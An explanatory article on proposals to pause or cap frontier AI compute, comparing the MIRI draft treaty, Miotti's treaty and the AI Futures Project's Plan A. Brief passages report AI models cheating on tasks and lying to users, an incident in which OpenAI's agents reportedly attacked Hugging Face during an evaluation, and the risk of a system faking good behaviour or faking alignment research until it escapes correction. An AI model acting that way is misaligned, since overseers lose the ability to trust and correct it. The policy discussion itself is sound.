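# A coordinated international pause or compute cap that delays transformative AI

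## What a pause or compute cap would restrict

A coordinated pause on advanced AI is a proposed agreement under which governments, led by the United States and China, would limit the computing power and research that go into the most capable AI systems. Some supporters want to postpone transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Others want to postpone only superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The main instrument in most treaty drafts is a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power used to train any AI system. No such agreement is in force, and the existing drafts, scenarios and essays differ on how much to stop and for how long.

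Those who favour a pause usually want time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want from it. They fear that developers will build superintelligence before anyone has solved that problem, and that humanity would not get a second try. Some also want time because of other concerns, such as mass unemployment or the power that the winner of an AI race would hold.

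In March 2023 Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). That November Miotti (2023) drafted one of the earliest treaties built around a compute cap, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. A month later Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, described what such a ban could look like in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.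 In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China put off superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sets no fixed period, but he thinks that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent them on alignment.

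### Why computing power is the handle

AI systems improve because developers use more chips, better algorithms and more or better data. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer feeds text through the network in small pieces called tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. With more chips, the developer can train a larger network or use more text. With better algorithms and better-chosen data, the developer can reach the same capability with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

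*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power behind the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

A government that wants to slow AI development has to control one of its inputs. Algorithms are hard to control because researchers can carry them across borders in their heads, and inspectors could not watch every mathematician. Data is hard to control because anyone with a copy of a dataset can make another. Chips are easier to control because they are physical, expensive and specialized, and frontier training (training at the level of the most capable models of the day) takes thousands of them. MIRI's *Summary* of the 2025 draft traces most AI chips to one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which uses machines that only ASML makes. Inspectors could monitor those firms.

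Limits on computing power also let a regulator step in before a dangerous model exists, because a developer has to assemble the chips first. Tests of a model's abilities come later, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that testers can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. They concede that computing power is only an indirect proxy for risk. Some developers use computation more efficiently than others, so a cap on training size can restrict a weak model and miss a stronger one.

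### Counting operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOPS, with a final S for "per second", measures the speed of a chip, a cluster of chips or a data center.

For language models a rule of thumb gives the size of a run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is a count of steps. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training algorithm works out how to correct it. So a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.67 trillion tokens needs

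6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1.67 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Miotti sets the main ceiling on training compute at 10^24 FLOP, as do Scher and colleagues. Developers could still choose how to divide that compute between model size and training data. For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens would use about the full amount.

A cap at 10^24 FLOP would be stricter than a freeze at the present level. It would limit new models to less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023, though better methods would make the new models more capable than that limit suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models, the first of them GPT-4, had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

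The same arithmetic converts a cap into a number of chips. Drafters often count in H100-equivalents. The Nvidia H100 is a data-center chip that performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer gets half of that speed in practice, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. Sixteen H100s, roughly the cluster that MIRI would expect at a well-funded university lab, would need about four years. Inspection is conceivable only because of this gap, since inspectors could leave small clusters alone as long as nobody finds a good way to join many of them into one.

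Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most training with 16 bits or fewer, so a treaty would need a rule for converting between them. A bigger problem is that the formula covers only the main training run. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm rewards success, and the computation a model uses to "think" before it answers. Both have mattered more since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, and Scher and colleagues list this shift as a risk to their own plan.

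### Four choices

Anyone who proposes a pause has to decide what to limit, whom to bind, how long the limits last and what ends them. Proposals that sound alike often differ on one of these.

Most proposals limit the size of training runs, but a cap on size alone leaves gaps, so drafters also propose restrictions on who may make, buy or stockpile chips, on research into better training methods, and on the use of finished models. The two treaty drafts set the same ceiling but differ on use. Miotti's draft would prohibit the possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP, which on a literal reading would outlaw GPT-4. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep the models they already have and stop only the training of stronger ones, so it would demand much less of AI companies and the hundreds of millions of people who use their products.

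In a sequel to his September essay, Amodei suggested a narrower limit on use: a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, likes the idea but thinks the period is too short because, in his group's model, it would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty.

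A cap can also limit capability directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on a common ceiling and stay under it until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One of his candidate measures is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Perplexity is closer to what people worry about than a count of operations. But each laboratory tests on different text, and a model can gain abilities after its main training run that the perplexity measured at that stage doesn't reflect. OpenAI's leaders followed a week later with an essay in which, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes it, the limits can change as confidence in safety techniques grows. A limit that the parties raise together in steps is a moving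 ceiling.

Amodei's plan would bind companies and countries in stages. Anthropic first binds itself by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Companies in democratic countries then coordinate with their governments' help, and those governments seek terms with authoritarian states. OpenAI's leaders want standards that laboratories agree on among themselves, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because they think a pause with fewer members would not last long. They estimate that an American pause alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple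 of years before someone else caught up. These are guesses based on the state of the race in 2025, but if they are roughly right, a few members could sustain a pause for months, while a pause of decades would need almost every country that could gather the chips.

How long a pause should last depends on what people want to do with the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 request for a pause made little sense because that year's models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now finds plenty to study. Thomas Larsen, one of the people behind Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one. Scher and colleagues say five years might cut the risk substantially, but they prepare for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

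An agreement can end on a date or on a condition. The 2023 signatories specified a minimum number of months. A halt is a pause with no end date, which the parties lift only when stated safety conditions hold. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ceiling once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency that would judge this evidence does not exist, and under his text the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. A fixed date avoids disputes over who judges the evidence, but the restrictions then end whether or not the safety problem is solved.

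### Transformative AI or superintelligence alone

Plan A would let AI become about as capable as the best human experts in every field, then hold it near that level through the later 2030s. This is narrower than a pause on advanced AI in general, which is how people often speak of a pause. In the post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year under this slowdown, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The Industrial Revolution did nothing so fast, so transformative AI has plainly arrived in this scenario, and the governments have delayed only superintelligence.

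The two treaty drafts would also restrict less capable systems. Miotti's draft would explicitly ban human-level AI. Scher and colleagues mention only superintelligence in their title, but they would halt development before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research, because such systems might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Halting at that point would probably delay transformative AI too. This is uncertain because existing models would remain in use, and businesses might still change a great deal as they learned to work with them. The later the halt began, the more capable those models would be, and the weaker the case that it delayed transformative AI.

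The effect of a ten-year delay depends on which AI the plan delays. If anything would keep the job market recognizable for ten more years, it would be a successful early halt, not Plan A.

### Treaties and company pauses

Several companies announced their own pauses in 2026. A company's pause covers only its own work, and it can resume when it likes. Its rivals need not stop. A treaty between states would bind governments, and through them every developer on their territory, with inspections so that each side could check on the other.

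OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks in August, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because it did not stop the company's research.

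## The case for a halt that lasts until AI can be built safely

Supporters of a halt want governments to stop every developer at once, and to keep them stopped until people know how to build superintelligence without losing control of it. Scher and colleagues have worked out this view in the most detail. They start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues recommend a halt if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and also if the chance of extinction is only about 10%.

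### Why stop, and why prepare for decades

Nobody can tell from a language model's parameters what it will do in a new situation, or edit the parameters to give it a chosen goal. Developers reward good behaviour in training and hope it carries over to new situations. Scher and colleagues think the results so far are poor. Users can still talk models into producing material that developers tried to block, and some models cheat on their tasks or lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. These should be the easy problems, because people survive the failures and can try again, whereas a superintelligence that went wrong might leave nobody able to correct it.

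This evidence shows that developers lack reliable control over today's models. It is weaker evidence of how hard the problem would be if people worked on it for thirty years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view that alignment won't be solved in time, but their argument depends only on the difficulty being unknown and the possible loss being enormous.

The 10% figure is based on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year, and Dario Amodei has given 10 to 25%. Most survey respondents went below 10%, but the argument holds even at a much lower probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts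 to 800 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million. Scher and colleagues point out that governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry, among others, over risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

A large risk doesn't justify a halt by itself, because a halt might only postpone the risk. If people restarted after twenty years with the same methods and the same ignorance, they would face the same 10% risk. Scher and colleagues also list several drawbacks: the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, investors would lose money, and governments could abuse some of their new powers. So the case for a halt depends on people using the time to lower the risk by more than the halt adds.

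Scher and colleagues plan for a halt that could last decades because a long agreement can be ended early, while a short one may be hard to extend. If governments signed for five years and then needed twenty, they would have to renegotiate just as everyone was preparing to race. Some supporters of a slowdown object that this reasoning confuses "we need decades" with "we might need decades", and the argument does support only the second claim. Scher and colleagues add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably want years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

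Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to stop until AI looks dangerous, because nobody can predict the training size at which a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to watch what people do with every copy, instead of only having to stop training. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models did not obviously help enough with AI research to create this problem. That judgment is now dated, since the waiting period that Amodei proposed a year later would be pointless if models still contributed little to AI research.

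Another alternative is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that any system strong enough may be too dangerous to build before it is solved. They also doubt that anyone could be confident such a system was honestly trying to help. Supporters of Plan A think some systems in between would be capable enough to speed up the research while people could still control them. Nobody has shown whether that range exists, and the two camps disagree about it more than about how bad an AI takeover would be.

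### What the draft agreement would require

The parties would promise not to build superintelligence or permit work that brings it materially closer. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the working rules are based on the number of computing operations.

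| Size of the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports the run first; inspectors must approve it and can monitor it | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

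In the middle band, a developer would submit its code and give staff of a new technical body supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

Unlike Miotti's treaty, the draft also has a rule for arithmetic of different precision. Inspectors would count the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not get under the ceiling by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

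The ceiling would rule out training many models as large as those that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted computation, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, used about five times. The largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the ceiling. They set the ceiling this low to leave a margin for better methods, citing an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the ceiling about 15 months after its release, so the limit already permits more capable models than it did when they proposed it.

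Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards and would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement.

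Because better methods would weaken any fixed ceiling, governments would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, including work on more efficient AI chips and on methods for training across many small sites. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. A division of the technical body would decide which research is restricted. That leaves the hardest drafting until later, and the team admits it doesn't yet have good answers about the details.

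An Executive Council would govern all this, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any decision to act, and either could veto changes that the technical body proposes. The exception is an emergency, when the head of the technical body could alter a threshold for thirty days. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of 15 countries that decides most questions by majority vote, so the other members could outvote the United States and China combined.

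The two governments seem more likely to sign the newer design, but either could block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because such inspections need the council's consent. Scher and colleagues expect each government to rely on its own intelligence services as well. A refusal would also look suspicious, though it wouldn't prove a violation.

If one party accused another of cheating, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a party could sabotage, seize or bomb the machines of any country that was trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never signed. The other parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. A country could leave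 with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment and would remain a possible target.

Scher and colleagues openly include the use of force because they think the deterrent works better if everyone understands it. The threat is plausible against a small country but much less believable between the United States and China, because a strike on either could start the kind of war that the agreement is supposed to help prevent.

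### Why sixteen chips

A cap on training compute works only if nobody can secretly exceed it. The size limit for unmonitored clusters therefore has to be low enough that a prohibited training run on one would take impractically long.

Suppose that a developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic gets 40% of an H100's top speed. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

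A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, which gives roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about five years. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so the hardware might be due for replacement before the run finished.

Training with 8-bit numbers halves the time to two and a half years, because the same chip performs about twice as many operations per second at that precision, and developers now know how to train that way. Scher and colleagues also assume 50% utilization instead of 40%, which brings the time down to two years, and the times in the table use this assumption. It would take about one year if developers learned to train well with 4-bit numbers, on chips that doubled their speed again. The draft's way of counting chips would not correct for this, because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that works twice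 as fast on numbers half as long counts the same. The technical body would have to lower the limit, and Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possible next step.

The limit of 16 enforces the upper ceiling better than the lower ones. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in just over a week. In about ten weeks, they could give a downloaded model as much further training as the draft allows, if the model fitted in the chips' memory. Both would be illegal without approval, but the limit on cluster size would not prevent them.

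Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. One critic thinks even 16 is needlessly strict. A cluster of that size, running 16-bit arithmetic at 50% use, would need about 2,000 years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, which had caused no catastrophe. The critic proposes 64 chips, which would still need about 50 years to match those runs if methods became ten times more efficient. The drafters answer that the disagreement is mostly about the ceiling. They want to keep people below 10^24 FLOP, which 64 chips would reach in six months with 8-bit arithmetic. The critic's number makes sense if today's largest models are safe enough, but anyone who believes they are also rejects the reason for setting the ceiling at that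 level.

### What AI would remain in use

Companies could keep running their existing chatbots in large data centers. Models that people have already downloaded would stay in circulation, since no government could recall every copy. Companies could also build new products around old models and write better prompts for them, because changing a prompt doesn't count as training.

The technical body could also grant exceptions to the ceiling, for example for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Factories could go on making AI chips for permitted uses, although the council could limit how many they make each year. Scher and colleagues want members to keep these benefits partly to encourage countries to join, since those outside the agreement would have trouble getting chips at all.

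However, if inspectors could not confirm what a data center was doing, its chips would have to be switched off until they could. How much AI people could keep using would therefore depend on how good the inspection methods were when the agreement took effect. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they warned that more capable models or new methods could change that.

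### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift the restrictions when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they take on, and when experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and theft, and a single development project that the whole world can monitor. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

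The draft doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but the whole council would have to agree to any amendment. Either superpower could therefore keep the halt in place indefinitely.

Some supporters of Plan A object that this is no exit plan. Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a body that can change the rules, and that this body could judge each proposal once developers bring it a credible safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe to build or use. The defenders think anything more specific would be made up, because the people making the decision will know far more than anyone does now.

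The critics reply that once the council starts to approve stronger systems one at a time, the world will be following something like Plan A, only years later. They also argue that the halt could slow the alignment research it is meant to allow time for. Besides time, researchers need computing power, money and talent, and probably capable models to test their ideas on and to help with the work. A broad ban on AI research would take some of that away.

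Defenders respond that alignment researchers could ask for an exception when a lack of computing power held them up. The draft allows this, since the technical body can permit runs above the ceiling for activities it considers safe. But it treats such runs as exceptions, doesn't organize a way to provide them, and lets either superpower veto them. This makes the condition about a record of success harder to meet, because researchers confined to small or old models would struggle to show that their methods work on much stronger ones. A halt with a large, well-funded research programme and regular access to bigger experiments would be easier to defend.

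Some people who want a long halt hope it can end once humans have become more intelligent, perhaps through genetics, and solved alignment themselves. That would take decades at best, and nobody knows how well it would work.

Scher and colleagues concede that the halt may end in a worse way. Leaders might find evidence of a secret project and have to either let it continue or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

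### A route in stages

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept these terms, and they sketch a route that begins with much less demanding ones.

1. The two governments jointly promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They start to track the chips and AI research in their own countries, and they fund work on inspection methods.
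2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other in confidence once a year about their most important AI systems, and give notice of very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test the inspections on each other, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments direct money and talent towards alignment and the social problems that superintelligence would bring.
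6. The world builds superintelligence with the solutions that it has found.

Scher and colleagues offer this as one possible path, without recommending it. The early steps are useful even if the later ones never happen. A government that knows where its chips are could act faster in a crisis, and both sides would learn which inspections work.

The route fits badly with the argument for stopping soon, though, because training continues through the first three stages and no stage has a deadline. If each took two years, developers would have six more years to build the systems that the agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI, in its later summary, expects that events could shorten this, such as an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or politicians coming to understand the danger. Governments that had completed the first stages would be better placed to respond,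 so the staged route may be best understood as preparation for a faster one.

### Other ways to halt

Miotti's 2023 treaty is shorter and leaves more to later negotiation. It has a second threshold below its ceiling, at 10^21 FLOP, which is a tenth of the newer draft's monitoring threshold. Developers above this second threshold would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as risk assessments and outside audits, but foreign inspectors would not have to approve each run. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips, and would practise stopping a training run or shutting off access to a model in an emergency.

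Miotti's proposed treaty would not directly restrict research into better algorithms. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute cap, on the understanding that they will have to lower it as algorithms improve. This spares researchers a great deal of surveillance, but it requires governments to agree repeatedly on tighter limits, while companies lose a little more each time. The treaty also leaves inspections to future talks, so in its first years each side would have to trust the other's reports more than the United States and China are likely to.

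Plan A includes its own version of a shutdown, called Plan S. Governments would ban research into better algorithms as well as frontier training, until the research became as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. The paper predicts that this would slow AI progress at least tenfold, and grants that Plan S is simpler than its main proposal and harder to get wrong. But AI companies would fight the ban, and the paper considers it plausible that the agreement would collapse within a decade. AI development might then restart from a better position, or it might restart in the middle of a world war or with a large stock of unused chips. If the agreement held, governments would still have to decide how to restart, and the paper suggests that the answer would probably look much like its main proposal. This matches the paper's general view, which Axios reported in July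 2026, that people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready but can't prevent it.

The fear that an agreement would collapse is a weaker reason to prefer Plan A than it seems, because Plan A also needs governments to cooperate for about a decade. If the agreement failed under Plan A, researchers would have spent the time working with stronger models, whereas if a shutdown failed, they would know less about such models but the models would not exist.

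A more drastic proposal is to dismantle the supply of advanced chips. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use, then break up the engineering teams to scatter their knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the industry could take a country a decade or more, which would give others plenty of time to notice and intervene. They still decided against the proposal because they think governments can track chips well enough to keep the benefits of using them.

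Dismantling would probably do more than the modest damage one supporter expects outside the AI industry, because some production lines for AI chips also make smartphone chips. A gentler version would stop only the production of AI chips and let existing ones wear out. Either version would make any hidden stock of chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips, which would be small in a world full of data centers, could be far ahead if those data centers were gone. One Plan A author raises this objection but still considers dismantling plausibly as good as Plan A, or better.

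Another option is to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research continue. One contributor to Plan A would prefer either this or a shutdown of more than 25 years, and thinks that limits on supply alone could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of large models, and governments would not have to decide which papers scientists may write. The estimate is a guess, and it assumes that most useful ideas need large experiments. If a few researchers with modest computers could find a much more efficient way to train AI, the delay would be far shorter.

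## The case for a timed slowdown that stops at expert-level AI

The AI Futures Project fears a race to superintelligence as much as supporters of a halt do, but doubts that governments could maintain a halt for as long as solving alignment might take. It proposes an international agreement to develop AI slowly and under inspection, then stop at expert-level AI, meaning systems that match the best human experts. Those systems would help solve alignment before the agreement broke down.

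*AI 2040* presents the group's plan as a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else act in their own interests and thwart America when doing so benefits them. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains this premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

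### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this timeline if nobody intervened. In the late 2020s, the American government sees a series of alarming new models and concludes that it is losing control. It hesitates to slow down alone because China would carry on. In 2029 it proposes a deal for both countries to slow down, and China accepts, partly because it is behind and would rather have an enforced tie than lose.

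Large-scale AI research then stops for about six months, according to the group's supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*. The two governments trace their existing chips through customer records and inspections, and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side can audit. Inspectors at the chip factories make sure new chips go there too. Alexander thinks engineers would need a year or two to get the monitoring equipment ready.

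Companies resume training once the inspections work, and make rapid progress in the early 2030s. They train under a capability limit that changes over time and can sell the resulting systems worldwide. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for access to AI, data centers on their territory and a share of the new wealth.

In the scenario, AI systems reach the level of the best human experts in 2035, and governments stop raising the limit on AI capability. Around 2040, when people are very confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this last step is quick only for the sake of the story. He would let the aligned systems take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

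The pause could also last longer than five years, and even indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in a post about an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. So although 2040 is the expected date for going further, the decision would depend on a judgment about alignment, as it would under a halt.

The governments also prepare for the deal to fail. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its chips there to keep the other from taking them, and the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks building so many data centers makes sense only if fast scaling brings large benefits and both the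 inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable.

### What the pause is for

In the group's forecast of an unrestricted race, AI goes from outperforming the top experts to superintelligence in two months. Plan A would stretch that period to about five years.

Kokotajlo argues that researchers will need much more than a few months. They may change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and each time they may have to stop, reassess and perhaps retrain a model from scratch. Safety measures also make AI more expensive to build, as seat belts and airbags do for cars, and they may make it take longer.

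Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't fix problems as they appear. Her example was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. He answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A capable system with bad goals might realize that people would correct it, and behave well until it no longer had to.

He doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment even in a decade. But he thinks it could plausibly take a few years with the honest help of a billion expert-level systems that thought a hundred times as fast as people. Those systems would nominally do 100 billion researcher-years of work a year, though the real gain would be smaller because they would have to wait for experiments and compete for the same chips.

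Supporters of a halt point out that it is hard to know whether such systems are honestly trying to help. Alexander hopes expert-level systems will be similar enough to today's that today's imperfect methods still partly work on them. But Plan A does not depend on this, because people would treat the systems as possibly hostile, keeping them in secure data centers, having humans and other AI systems watch their work, and constantly testing the defences. The first task would be to get the systems to do honest alignment research instead of faking it. In the best case, the systems would then help design a new kind of AI whose good behaviour researchers could prove mathematically.

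The pause would also spread power more widely. In a race, a few companies or one government might end up controlling the best systems. If everyone stops at the same ceiling, firms and countries that are behind can catch up. Kokotajlo expects customers in the late 2030s to choose among many similar products with published details of how they were made. The group also hopes that people could turn to a foreign system if their own government used AI for propaganda. But a determined government could block foreign systems, so this option protects people best where they already have some freedom.

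### Why not wait longer

Alexander mainly worries that an agreement on a longer delay would collapse. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If governments did nothing useful for fifty years, they would probably end up racing to build AI again. But START is also somewhat encouraging for supporters of a longer pause, because it lasted about three times as long as Plan A needs.

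A longer pause would also give a covert project time to gain a decisive advantage, which the group estimates would take more than a decade with the chips a government could hide.

Legal research would also weaken the agreement by improving chips and algorithms. Training that takes a data center the size of a city today might eventually be possible on a university's computers. Inspectors could not find every such computer, so neither government could be sure that the other was complying. Alexander thinks preventing this altogether could take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

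He also argues, in a point that is not in the scenario's main text, that the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers accumulates while people wait for AI that could help prevent them. He thinks this is a reason to delay for decades rather than centuries.

These are good reasons to use an agreement before it fails, but someone could accept all of them and still prefer to hold AI at its 2029 level for fifteen years rather than build expert-level AI. The group itself advises people to prefer Plan S, its version of a shutdown, to Plan A insofar as they think the deal would be stable and that more capable systems would help little with safety or add too much danger. The reasons for using an agreement before it fails would also count against Plan A if alignment were still unsolved in 2040, because an indefinite pause at expert level would weaken over time like any other.

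### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish nearly all their AI research as they do it. Its supplement distinguishes between data centers that only run finished models for customers and those that develop new ones. At the development centers, anyone could look at the code, methods and experiments, or buy computing time and study the newest models on the same terms as a company's own staff. The parameters of finished models would stay secret, along with some of the training data, because a stolen model would help covert projects and people who want to make biological weapons.

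The group also considered two more secretive arrangements that would still allow new training.

| Arrangement | Who could see the research | Share of new methods likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites; the public would get edited reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | About 14% |

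The group calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. Some methods would not leak even under full transparency, since part of the progress comes from large datasets that are hard to carry away. Filtering would contain only somewhat more, because researchers would go home knowing the ideas. Governments could prevent most leaks only by confining the researchers, and then outsiders could not oversee them properly.

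The *AI 2040 transparency plan* favours openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects. Regulators would have to decide repeatedly which methods are too dangerous. If the research were secret, the only well-informed experts would work for AI companies, which profit from permissive decisions. Publishing it would let academics and rival companies look for mistakes in a safety case, and courts could check whether a regulator was being fair. Openness would also make it much harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

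The group hopes that openness will make companies less eager to race. For example, many current models reason in text that people can read, which helps researchers notice bad intentions. A company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in a form nobody can read, and would then have a motive to play down the danger. It would have less reason to develop the method if every rival could copy it at once.

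Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned whether requiring researchers to publish would slow research. Scientists often publish for recognition, and Google freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A publication requirement might therefore attract talented researchers and speed up the work. One reader reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found this argument compelling in a podcast and agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. That makes openness useful mainly for inspecting research and much less useful for slowing it.

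Openness could also spread dangerous methods. Someone might use a newly published technique to improve a model that people have already downloaded, and nobody can take back a published idea. One reader would restrict advanced research to people with security clearance and make it a serious crime to share the results. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but said he was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support. Another participant pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew an extremely efficient method, either could use it in secret. Secrecy would do more to stop terrorists and small laboratories than to stop those two governments, which are best placed to run a covert project.

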